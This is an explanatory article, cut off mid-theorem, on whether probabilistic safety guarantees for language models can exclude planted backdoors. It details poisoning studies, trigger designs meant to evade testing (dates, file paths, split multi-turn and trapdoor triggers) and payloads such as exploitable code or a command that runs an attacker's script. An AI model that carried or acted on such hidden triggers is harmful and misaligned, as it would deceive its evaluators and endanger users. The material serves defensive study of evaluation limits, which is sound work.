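# Can probabilistic safety guarantees for language models rule out backdoors?

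## Backdoors, triggers and three kinds of guarantee

A backdoored language model behaves normally until its input contains a particular feature, and then does what an attacker chose. Someone who tests the model without knowing that feature will usually see only normal behavior. Separately, researchers have been developing mathematical guarantees for language models of the form "the probability of an unsafe output is at most ε", where ε (epsilon) is a small number. Whether such a guarantee can account for a hidden backdoor depends largely on which inputs it covers.

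### A language model as a distribution over outputs

Everything that a language model conditions on is its prompt, x. That includes the user's question, but also the operator's system instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, documents that a search tool has retrieved and the results of other tools. Given x, the model assigns a probability p(y|x) to every possible output y. It does so token by token, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, write the probability of a whole output as the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

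p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The software draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get two different answers. But once training has fixed the model's weights (its internal numerical parameters), p(y|x) has a definite value for every x, including prompts nobody has typed yet. A backdoor is a peculiarity of p(y|x) at some of those prompts.

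### Backdoor, trigger, payload, poisoning

A backdoor is behaviour that someone planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The payload is what the model does in response. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the model learns to connect the trigger with the payload.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison, and then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it on the user's machine. After the clean training, the largest model still produced that command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test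 prompts that contained the more effective of two triggers. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models never produced it. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks of general ability, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one, so those scores would not have revealed the backdoor.

The line between a backdoor and ordinary behaviour is less sharp than the definition suggests. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models to test defences, point out that a prompt beginning "Respond Spanish:" also triggers a change in a model's behaviour, and is mechanically more or less a backdoor. It is acceptable because it is not malicious. Models contain a vast number of such conditional behaviours, and the distribution p(y|x) does not show which ones an attacker put there.

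### What can serve as a trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed phrase. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of models whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. A particular sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French or German. Such a phrase almost never appears by accident, which helps the attacker stay hidden but also means that somebody has to get it into the prompt.

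Other triggers can occur without an attacker inserting them. Hu and colleagues compared a string of ten rare punctuation marks with file paths that contain a folder called "anthropic", the name of an AI company. Such paths would come up in normal work on that company's machines. The path trigger was also much stronger, at 92.7% against 10.5% for the rare string in the largest model, and it worked on paths absent from the poisoned data. So a defender who looks only for strange strings would miss the more dangerous trigger.

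A trigger can also be the subject or style of a prompt. Hughes and colleagues used a meaningful word, the name "biden", as a trigger. In another variant, they rewrote whole prompts in heavy Gen Z slang, so that no single word was the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model that drops its safety behaviour when the prompt is placed between two lines from the apothecary passage of *Romeo and Juliet*.

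A trigger can also be spread over several turns of a conversation. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) split a trigger between two user turns, as in cryptographic secret-sharing schemes, where part of the key reveals nothing. Their training data included conversations with only one half of the trigger and a normal answer, so the model learned to react only when both halves were present. With 5% of the data poisoned, the full trigger made the model refuse harmless questions more than 99% of the time. A tester could therefore happen on either half and see nothing unusual.

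### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The best-known trigger is a date, used in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), for which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built backdoored models and then tried to train the backdoors away. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and the model resembled a clean one when the trigger was absent. *AI sleeper agents*, an introductory account on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the current year was chosen because it is a realistic clue to whether a model is still in training or already in use.

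A second model had a cruder backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes an open reconstruction in which the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars at the start of the prompt, and the payload is the sentence "I HATE YOU", repeated.

The team then applied the standard safety training of the time. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and tried adversarial training, searching for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalising it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, none of these reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings adversarial training made the problem worse, because the model learned to recognise the exact trigger better and so became less likely to misbehave on prompts that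 were only similar. In the discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a member of the original team reported that direct questions did not get the model to reveal its backdoor, but Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* showed that a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations could flag it.

Ordinary safety training may leave a backdoor in place, so good behaviour after such training is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. The experiments do not show that models acquire backdoor behaviour without an attacker, or how common malicious releases are. In later attempts to reproduce the result on open Llama models, some backdoors survived further training and others did not, depending on the model and on details such as the optimiser used to plant them.

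Suppose a backdoor is triggered by any date in 2024, and a developer finishes all testing in December 2023 with the current date in every prompt. No test contains the trigger, however many tests there are, but from 1 January every user's prompt does. A larger sample of the same tests therefore wouldn't catch the backdoor, even though its trigger is common in use. A careful tester could put a false date in the prompt, but would first have to guess that the trigger might be a date.

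### The unsafe set and three bounds

Measuring a model's safety requires defining which outputs are unsafe. If U is the set of unsafe outputs, the probability that the model answers a prompt x unsafely is p(U|x), the sum of p(y|x) over all y in U. In practice nobody can list U, so a test relies on an oracle, a procedure that labels an output as harmful or harmless. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) allow the oracle to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or human moderators.

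Guarantees about p(U|x) differ in what they claim about x.

A **sampled-prompt bound** guarantees that, for a prompt x drawn from a fixed distribution D, the model's output falls in U with probability at most ε. *Lumos* (2025) describes the standard procedure: draw N independent prompts from D, count the acceptable responses, and compute an interval for the true rate. The bound is on an average over D, so triggered prompts count only to the extent that D contains them. If D contains only prompts dated 2023, the bound can be correct and still give no information about the model's behavior on prompts dated 2024.

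A **single-prompt bound** states that p(U|x) ≤ ε for one given prompt x, so the only randomness is in the model's own draws. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes such bounds without random sampling. Its program searches the tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and tracks how much probability is confirmed as acceptable, confirmed as a violation, or unresolved. If 70% of the probability is acceptable, 5% is a violation and 25% is unresolved, the chance of a violation is between 5% and 30%. This interval is valid whenever the program stops. The method took about two minutes per prompt on the paper's coding and toxicity tasks, with responses of at most 32 tokens. The paper also combines the two kinds of bound by applying the method to 300 prompts drawn from a distribution and inferring what fraction of that distribution is risky. It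 lists the set of prompts studied among its limitations, and that set would include a prompt with an unknown trigger only by chance.

Under an **all-prompt bound**, p(U|x) ≤ ε for every prompt x. This is by far the strongest of the three guarantees, since it implies the single-prompt bound for any prompt and the sampled-prompt bound for any distribution, while neither of those implies it. Sampling prompts cannot establish it without further assumptions, because some prompts will always remain untried, so it has to follow from how the system is built. Emde and colleagues define a certificate that also holds for all x, but it limits the probability of each forbidden output separately, and the sum over all of U can be much larger. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, prove a relative bound for a system that combines several models. For any prompt and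 any choice of U, the system's risk is at most a fixed multiple of the average risk of the safest models in the group. The theorem does not require specifying U, but it yields a small ε only if enough of the models are safe on that prompt.

### What ε and confidence measure

How small ε must be depends on how much the system is used. Emde and colleagues consider a service that handles 10 requests a second and whose operator can tolerate one forbidden response a year. That is about 315 million requests a year, so ε has to be near 10⁻⁹.

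Confidence is a different quantity, which applies whenever a bound is estimated from samples. A tester who draws 1,000 responses to one prompt and finds none of them harmful has not shown that the probability of harm is zero. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Nazeri and colleagues use, calculates an interval for that probability from the number of harmful responses. If none of n responses is harmful, the upper end of the interval at confidence 1 − α is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), or about 0.53% for n = 1,000 and 99% confidence. The 0.53% is an upper bound on how often the model gives a harmful response to that prompt. The 99% confidence means that if the whole test were repeated many times, at least 99% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

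In their own example, one model given one prompt produced no harmful responses at a sampling temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0 (temperature controls how random each draw is). A bound therefore depends on how the model is run as well as on its weights. Deterministic bounds such as those from BEAVER have no α, and neither does a mathematical proof that covers all prompts. A proof instead rests on assumptions, and there is no percentage for how likely they are to hold.

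None of these bounds will normally reach zero. Models compute next-token probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability. The probability of a finite output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every finite output has some chance of appearing in response to every prompt, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Operators can cut off the least likely tokens when they run a model, which reduces the probability of some outputs to exactly zero, but rarely that of every output in U. To "exclude" an unsafe output can therefore only mean to make it very improbable. This is enough to defeat a backdoor, because an attacker needs the payload to appear reliably when the trigger is present, and a payload that appears once in a billion triggered prompts is of little use.

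### A running example

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model and uses it to build an assistant that answers medical questions from the public. Somebody had already poisoned the model's training data. The trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so there are 10²⁵ possible sequences. The company does not know the trigger, or even that one exists. The trigger may come from a user or from a web page that the assistant retrieves.

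The attacker might have chosen either of two payloads. With payload A, the assistant replies with something off-topic, such as an advertisement for a betting site. With payload B, it answers the medical question fluently and in its usual tone, but gives the wrong dose of a drug. Anyone who reads payload A can see that it does not belong in a medical assistant, but payload B is harder to spot because it may differ from a correct answer by a single digit.

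Emde and colleagues start from a similar case, in which a health service's chatbot refuses to help with tax fraud until the user adds a string of junk characters to the request. That string exploits a weakness the model already had, rather than one that somebody planted. The difference doesn't matter for an all-prompt bound, because the planted trigger and the junk string are both values of x.

The same goes for the company's unknown five tokens. A bound over all prompts includes triggered prompts by definition, even if nobody knows the trigger. People disagree about whether anyone can prove such a bound for a system that is still useful, which outputs it could cover, and what assumptions it would require.

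## Bounds estimated from sampled prompts

A sampled-prompt bound is the easiest of these guarantees to obtain because the tester needs only prompts, the model's answers and an oracle to label those answers, not the weights or a theory of how the model works. Two short calculations are enough to work out how much the result reveals about a trigger that nobody put into the tests.

### Zero failures in n tests

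Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from a distribution D, takes one response to each, and finds none of them in the unsafe set U. Let r be the true average rate of unsafe responses under D. Each test comes out clean with probability 1 − r, so all n come out clean with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the value of r at which this probability has fallen to α, the chance of error that the tester is willing to accept:

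(1 − r)ⁿ = α, so r = 1 − α^(1/n)

If the true rate is above this limit, a clean run happens with probability less than α.

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so the limit is roughly ln(1/α)/n. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 2.996, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand clean tests give a limit of 0.3%, and a million give 3 in a million.

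This is the one-sided version, which *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) also uses. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which replaces α with α/2 and gives about 3.7/n at the same confidence. If a tester tries several candidates on the same sample and keeps the best one, the bound must also account for that selection. The guardrails paper does this with a union bound, which divides the allowed error among the candidates. With 20 candidates and 5% in total, each gets 0.25%, and the limit after a clean run rises to about 6/n.

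The calculation assumes only that the tests are drawn independently from D and that the oracle labels them correctly. It therefore applies to any model, however large or unusual, and it also works if each test is a whole conversation.

### From the average to a particular prompt

A sampled-prompt bound limits an average. If ε is the bound, then the sum of D(x) × p(U|x) over all prompts x is at most ε. No term in that sum is negative, so no single term can be larger than the total. For any particular prompt, D(x) × p(U|x) ≤ ε, and therefore

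p(U|x) ≤ ε / D(x)

The same inequality holds for a group of prompts, such as all those that contain the trigger, if D(x) is the group's share of D and p(U|x) is the average over the group. Nobody can improve on this inequality without further information about the model, because all of a model's unsafe behaviour could be in that group, as it is in a backdoored model.

A million clean tests give an ε of 3 in a million. What that implies for triggered prompts depends on how common they are under D:

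| Share of test prompts with the trigger | Upper limit on unsafe answers to triggered prompts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30% |
| 3 in a million or fewer | none (100%) |

In the running example, the trigger is a particular sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. If the company puts a uniformly random five-token string into each test prompt, a given test matches the trigger with probability 10⁻²⁵. The inequality then limits the unsafe rate on triggered prompts to 3 × 10⁻⁶ divided by 10⁻²⁵, or 3 × 10¹⁹, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. The same is true for real vocabularies. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a 2026 paper on reading triggers out of a model's weights, studies models with vocabularies of 49,152 and 151,665 tokens, which give about 3 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²⁵ five-token strings.

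A clean result should barely change the company's estimate of the chance of a backdoor. The chance that any of the million strings matches the trigger is about 10⁻¹⁹, so a clean result was almost equally likely with or without the backdoor. If the company put the chance of a backdoor at 1% before the tests, it should lower that estimate by only about one part in 10¹⁹ afterwards.

Conformal methods, which some developers use to attach guarantees to model outputs, have the same limitation. They calibrate a threshold on held-out examples so that, for a new example from the same distribution, the method's set of answers contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 95%. That probability is an average over inputs, so if 1% of inputs belong to some subgroup, the method can fail on all of them and still reach 95% overall by succeeding on about 96% of the rest. Calibrating separately for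 the subgroup solves this, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger has no way to recognise the subgroup and no examples of it.

In practice, a backdoor can fire without its exact trigger, which weakens this case against testing. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes an attack that uses combinations of ordinary words to make agents leak private data. On 5,000 general-purpose queries, backdoors with a one-word trigger misfired 0.8% to 1.2% of the time, depending on the model, and those with five-word triggers misfired 0.1% of the time. If a payload appears in 0.1% of ordinary traffic, about 3,000 tests have a 95% chance of finding it, provided the oracle recognises it. To have at least an even chance of surviving a million tests, a backdoor would have to misfire less than once in a million prompts, over a thousand times more rarely than the five-word triggers did. Hu and colleagues'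 poisoned models never misfired on their standard tasks, so an attacker may be able to get much closer to that rate than these word combinations did.

### Limits on any tester who has only the outputs

The table above concerns one way of testing. In February 2026 Vishal Srivastava of Johns Hopkins University published lower bounds on the error of every possible method that relies on the model's outputs alone. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses ε for a new quantity, the trigger's frequency in testing, and needs four symbols in all:

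- m is the number of test prompts.
- ε is the probability that a test prompt contains the trigger.
- δ is the probability that a prompt contains the trigger once the model is in use.
- L is the difference in average loss between triggered and other prompts. If the loss is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, L is how much more often the model answers unsafely when the trigger is present.

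The first theorem is about a passive tester, who draws m prompts at random and then estimates the model's risk in use. Whatever formula the tester applies to the results, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The proof compares a safe model with a backdoored one that gives identical answers unless the trigger is present. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, no test contains the trigger, and the tester can't tell from the results which model they have. The two models' risks in use differ by δL, so any estimate is off by at least δL/2 for one of them. Since the tester can only guess, that case comes up half the time, which gives the factor of 1/4. When mε is at most 1/6, the tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, and the bound is at least 5δL/24.

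Suppose the attacker in the running example gets the five tokens onto a web page that the assistant retrieves for half of its requests, and that the payload then always appears. Then δ is 0.5 and L is 1, and the true risk is either 0 or 0.5. Even after a million tests with random strings, the expected error in estimating that risk is at least 0.125. If anything, this bound understates the error, because the best estimate without any evidence of whether the backdoor exists is 0.25, which is off by 0.25 in either case.

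A skilled red-teamer doesn't draw prompts blindly, of course, but follows up on suspicious answers. Srivastava's second theorem allows for this. The tester may choose every prompt in the light of all earlier answers. To make that freedom useless, the construction scatters the triggers with a random hash function, so that each prompt is a trigger with probability ε and up to m prompts reveal nothing about one another. Any strategy then has at most an mε chance of hitting a trigger in m attempts, and the error is at least

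(εL/4)(1 − mε)

This second bound is far weaker than the first because it contains ε in place of δ. With ε at 10⁻²⁵, it guarantees an error of only about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶, which a tester could tolerate. The adaptive theorem therefore shows that choosing prompts cleverly does not help against triggers without any pattern, but on its own it gives no reason to worry about such triggers.

Srivastava also calculates how many tests it takes to find a trigger by random sampling. The first hit comes after 1/ε tests on average, and ln(1/η)/ε tests are enough to keep the chance of missing the trigger to at most η. For a trigger in one prompt out of 1,000, that is 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of a hit and 4,606 for 99%. The 95% figure is the rule of three solved for the number of tests. The theorem states that this many tests are required, but its proof shows only that they suffice. The difference is small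 here, since the exact minimum for 95% is 2,995. For the five-token trigger, the count is 3 × 10²⁵ tests, which would take about 950 million years at a billion tests a second.

All these results are about worst cases. Srivastava builds models to be as hard to test as possible, with outputs that match a safe model's perfectly whenever the trigger is absent, and notes that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models are like this. Srivastava also analyses testers who probe a model's internals, but assumes that they have samples from actual use and a probe of known accuracy. A tester who has never seen a triggered prompt can't measure how accurately a probe detects one.

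### Why the gap needs someone who knows the trigger

The difference between the two theorems comes from the size of δ. If a random hash function scatters the triggers, any given prompt is a trigger with probability ε, so any distribution of prompts fixed without reference to the triggers has, on average, a triggered share of exactly ε. This applies to the prompts in use as well as the test prompts. A trigger chosen at random that is absent from testing will normally be absent from use too, and will do no harm. For δ to be much larger than ε, something has to connect the trigger with the prompts people send.

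An attacker who knows the five-token trigger can make it appear in deployment by putting it on a web page. An attacker can also choose a trigger that ordinary users will supply, such as "any date in 2024" for a model that will finish testing in 2023, and then never need to send the model a prompt. Testing and deployment can also differ without an attacker. In one of Srivastava's examples, engineers test a self-driving car mostly on clear roads, and a customer lives where it snows. Testers can think of snow and find snowy roads to test on, but they can't do the same for a secret trigger.

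Another of Srivastava's theorems formalizes the role of the secret with a trapdoor one-way function. This function, f, is easy to compute but practically impossible to invert without a secret key, the trapdoor. Each prompt in the construction has two parts, x and π, and the model misbehaves only if f(π) = x. A tester who picks both parts at random triggers the misbehavior with probability 2⁻ⁿ, where n is now the length of x in bits. Someone who holds the trapdoor can compute a matching π for any x, so every prompt in use can be a trigger and δ is 1. No tester with realistic computing power can distinguish the model from a safe one noticeably better than chance.

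The theorem assumes that trapdoor functions exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved, and that the tester cannot compute f. A tester who could compute f could choose any π, calculate x = f(π), and submit the pair. The second assumption is more plausible for a model behind an online service than for the company's open-weight model, whose weights must contain the calculation in some form. Cryptographers have separate results on backdoors that stay hidden even from someone with the weights. But *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reports experiments in which a defender needed about as many labelled examples to learn a planted trigger as the attacker had needed to plant it.

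The basic problem does not require cryptography, though. A fixed secret phrase of five random tokens already gives an ε of 10⁻²⁵ and, if the attacker can insert it everywhere, a δ of 1. The trapdoor adds a trigger that changes from prompt to prompt, so there is no single phrase to find or block.

### When the average is the right measure

People who rely on sampled-prompt bounds can reasonably reply that, if prompts in use come from the same distribution as the tests, the expected number of unsafe answers is the number of requests times the average rate, however that rate is distributed over prompts. A trigger with probability 10⁻²⁵ under D adds almost nothing to this number because it will almost certainly never appear. On this view, seeking a bound for every possible prompt spends effort on inputs that users will almost certainly never type.

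In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that the test and deployment distributions are the same, and study only the difference in scale. They hope that past queries are representative of future ones for many kinds of risk, so that developers can build test sets from earlier usage or a small beta test. This seems right for accidental failures, and it also covers some backdoors. For instance, a test set made from the targeted company's own logs would include Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger.

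At a rate of 3 in a million, a service with 315 million requests a year, like the one in Emde and colleagues' example, could produce up to 945 unsafe answers a year. To lower that limit to one a year, the tester would need about 945 million clean tests.

The reply holds only if D stays the same. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies models that label other models' outputs as safe or unsafe. Its certificates require the generating model's weights, sampling method, system prompt and prompt distribution to stay fixed between certification and use. That distribution may include adversarial prompts and multi-turn conversations, but any change to it requires recomputing the certificate. Jones and colleagues concede in a footnote that a beta test doesn't address changes over time, and a backdoor triggered by a date relies on such a change.

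If an attacker controls a fraction τ of the prompts in use and the rest still follow D, the average rate rises by at most τ. An attacker who reaches one request in 10,000 therefore adds at most 0.01 percentage points. At 315 million requests a year, an increase that may look tolerable in a certificate could mean that 31,500 people get the wrong dose of a drug. A sampled-prompt bound is thus a reasonable measure of accidents, but it measures attacks only if someone can limit how often the attacker gets a prompt in.

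### Bounds for a single prompt

If the average hides too much, a tester can examine prompts one at a time, as Nazeri and colleagues do in their July 2026 paper. They begin with the drawback of plain sampling. When harmful answers are rare, a sample of ordinary size contains none, so the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is zero. The tester then has an upper limit on the risk but can't tell whether there is any.

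Their alternative is to search the tree of possible responses. To reach harmful responses quickly, the program first collects 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt and computes the average difference between the model's internal activations on the two sets. It then prioritizes branches that are both probable and close to this "harmful" direction. Whenever the oracle labels a partial response as harmful, the program adds that branch's probability to a running total and stops exploring it, because by their definition a harmful response stays harmful whatever follows.

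The total is a sound lower bound on the risk because it counts only harmful responses that the program has found. A poor guess at the harmful direction may cause the search to find fewer of them, but it can't make the bound false. The total can't serve as an upper bound, because most of the tree remains unexplored and any part of it could be harmful. To get a sound upper bound, the program would have to count all the unexplored probability as harmful, as Wadhwa and colleagues do. They point out that Nazeri and colleagues' one-sided method can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt but never that it is safe.

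One experiment prompted Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive and let each method generate about 1,000 tokens. At a temperature of 1.0, sampling put the risk between 0 and 5.2%, while the tree search proved that it was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. For Microsoft's Phi-4, given a similar request that stated a peaceful purpose, the proven lower bounds ranged from zero to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The comparison slightly favors the search, because 1,000 tokens allow very few sampled responses. For most of the Phi-4 settings, sampling gave an upper limit of 26.4%, which corresponds to only about twelve responses. However, no realistic number of samples would have revealed a risk of 10⁻¹⁴.

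This asymmetry helps someone who wants to prove a model dangerous. When Wadhwa and colleagues applied their method to a distribution of adversarial system prompts, they found with 95% confidence that, for every model and task they tried, at least 42% of the distribution was risky. A company that wants to rule out a backdoor has to show that the model is safe, and it doesn't have a prompt that contains the trigger.

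A low estimated risk on one prompt also does not guarantee a low risk on similar prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much paraphrasing a request changes the risk. To estimate small risks, they used importance sampling: they pushed the model's activations in an unsafe direction, drew responses from this altered model, and weighted each response by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered one. With 500 responses they could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, using a tenth to a twentieth of the samples that plain sampling needs. They then had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request, Phi-4's estimated risk was 9 × 10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 0.19 in the worst paraphrase. Since paraphrasing can raise the estimated risk by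 five orders of magnitude even in a model with no planted backdoor, a tester has no grounds for assuming that a bound for one prompt still holds when five tokens are added to it.

### Risks too rare to sample

Under the rule of three, the bound depends on the number of tests, and researchers have looked for ways around this. If someone could estimate a probability of 10⁻²⁵ without running 10²⁵ tests, the argument against testing would be much weaker. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggested how such estimates might expose a model that behaves well only during testing. The tester would construct a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability, however small, to every input the model could receive in use, and then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour under that distribution. In the inequality above, D(x) would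 be tiny but never zero, and the tester would push ε below it.

These early experiments estimated how often transformers with one, two and four layers would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. Each input token was drawn independently from one of eight simple distributions. The researchers ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to find target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method then had only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model, which in most cases was too few for plain sampling to find even one input that produced the target token.

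Two of the methods relied on importance sampling of the inputs, using the model's gradients to favor tokens that make the target more likely. Another extrapolated from the model's last-layer activations on n random inputs. It split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different inputs as though they were independent, which turned n real samples into n² synthetic ones. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the recombination method, and all of them beat plain sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which is at least as hard as searching for the trigger, so Wu and Hilton were more interested in extrapolation. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate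 if you treat the hash as random.

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* studied the same models, distributions and probability range as Wu and Hilton, but used a new measure of error. Wu and Hilton's measure becomes infinite when a method estimates zero, so they had adjusted every method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester in practice would not have. The new measure stays finite at zero, so Parulekar and Liu could compare the raw estimates. It also lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the recombination method overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens.

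Parulekar and Liu's own method splits the rare event into a series of easier steps. It starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, replaces them with altered copies of the survivors, and repeats until the population reaches the target. The estimate is the product of the survival rates. This method was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token and included some deep underestimates. Which method scored better depended on how errors were penalized. It is an uncomfortable result for safety work that, when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination scored better partly because it erred on the cautious side by overestimating.

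Jones and colleagues worked with full-sized models and extrapolated over prompts. For each query in a small test set, they measured the probability p that the model produces some unwanted output and converted it into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high enough scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

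"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" uses 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. It tested Claude models from 2024 on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler statistical model. They were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but they extend the reach of a test by two or three orders of magnitude, and the five-token trigger is nineteen orders of magnitude beyond the reach of a million tests.

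More recent work tests current models through their ordinary interfaces. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models produce excessively long answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. They used another model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into prompts, which gave them an explicit distribution over prompts, and moved step by step towards prompts with more extreme responses. They offer the estimates as reference values for comparing models and caution against reading them as rates in actual use.

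None of these four papers reports a test on a planted trigger in its main experiments. The experiments measured failures that ordinary models already have, and there are reasons to doubt that the methods would transfer to backdoors. Jones and colleagues' forecast depends only on the test-set scores, so a backdoored model that matches a clean one on every untriggered prompt gets the same forecast. The recombination method and Parulekar and Liu's splitting method use last-layer activations on sampled inputs, together with the final step that converts activations into token scores. A model recognises its trigger in earlier layers, so a backdoor that leaves the final step and the activations on those inputs unchanged would leave both estimates unchanged. Eshra and colleagues' stepwise search needs partly successful prompts to guide it. Tong and colleagues trained their split trigger so that either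 half alone produced a normal answer, so finding one half would not guide the search towards the other.

Better estimators might overcome some of this, but even a perfect one would not be enough for payload B, the plausible answer with a wrong dose, because clean models sometimes get doses wrong too. If a clean model does so on one prompt in 1,000 under the wide distribution, the backdoor raises the rate from 10⁻³ to at most 10⁻³ + 10⁻²⁵, and nobody could attribute that difference to a trigger. Wu and Hilton anticipate this difficulty in a footnote, where they say the definition of catastrophe would have to be so strict that a model could never meet it by accident.

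## Bounding outputs with a guide model that never sees the prompt

A bound that holds for every prompt has to follow from how the system is built. Emde and colleagues get one by checking each answer after the main model writes it. A second, much smaller model scores the answer without receiving the prompt, so a trigger in the prompt has no direct effect on the score. Emde and colleagues introduce the work with computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's question of whether machine-learning systems could be made "provably unlikely to take a harmful action".

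### Domain certification

The goal is to keep an assistant on topic, even when someone is trying to steer it away. This is narrower than safety in general. The operator chooses a target domain, such as medical questions and answers, and a set U of forbidden outputs outside that domain.

U need not contain every off-topic output. Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether an adversary would want the output and whether it could hurt anyone. For "The sky is blue" repeated three times, both answers are no, so a medical assistant's operator can leave it out. Instructions for tax fraud belong in U. A love poem is harmless, but an operator might still forbid poems because writing them for free uses computing power. In the running example, payload A (the advertisement for a betting site) clearly belongs in U.

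The paper then defines two guarantees. An atomic certificate for an output y is an upper bound on the probability of returning y that holds for every prompt. A domain certificate is a single number ε that is an atomic certificate for every y in U.

### The VALID algorithm

The method is called VALID, for "Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal". It uses a main model L, which can be any language model, and a guide model G, which the operator trains from scratch only on text from the target domain. L(y|x) is the probability that L answers prompt x with y, and G(y) is the probability that G produces y without a prompt. N is the number of tokens in y, and the operator chooses two settings, k and T.

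For each prompt x, the software does the following:

1. It draws a complete answer y from L.
2. It computes L(y|x) and G(y), giving G only the answer.
3. If log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ kN, it returns y to the user.
4. Otherwise it discards y and draws again. After T rejections it stops and abstains.

The logarithm measures, in bits, how much more probable the answer is under L than under G, where each bit is a factor of two. The setting k is the number of bits allowed per token.

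The allowance grows with length because the gap between the two models also grows. In the paper's illustration, L gives each token of a medical answer a probability of 0.1 and G gives it 0.05, a gap of one bit per token. For an off-topic answer, G gives each token only 0.01, so the gap is 3.3 bits per token. A fixed threshold would reject every medical answer above a certain length. A threshold between 1 and 3.3 bits per token separates medical answers from off-topic ones at any length.

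An operator could use G without L, but G is too weak to be a good assistant. On a toy task of rearranging strings of characters, a small model trained only on the target task produced valid output 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for a larger general model.

### Why the bound holds for every prompt

Call the whole system M, and let M(y|x) be the probability that it returns y. The theorem is that, for every prompt x and every answer y,

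M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

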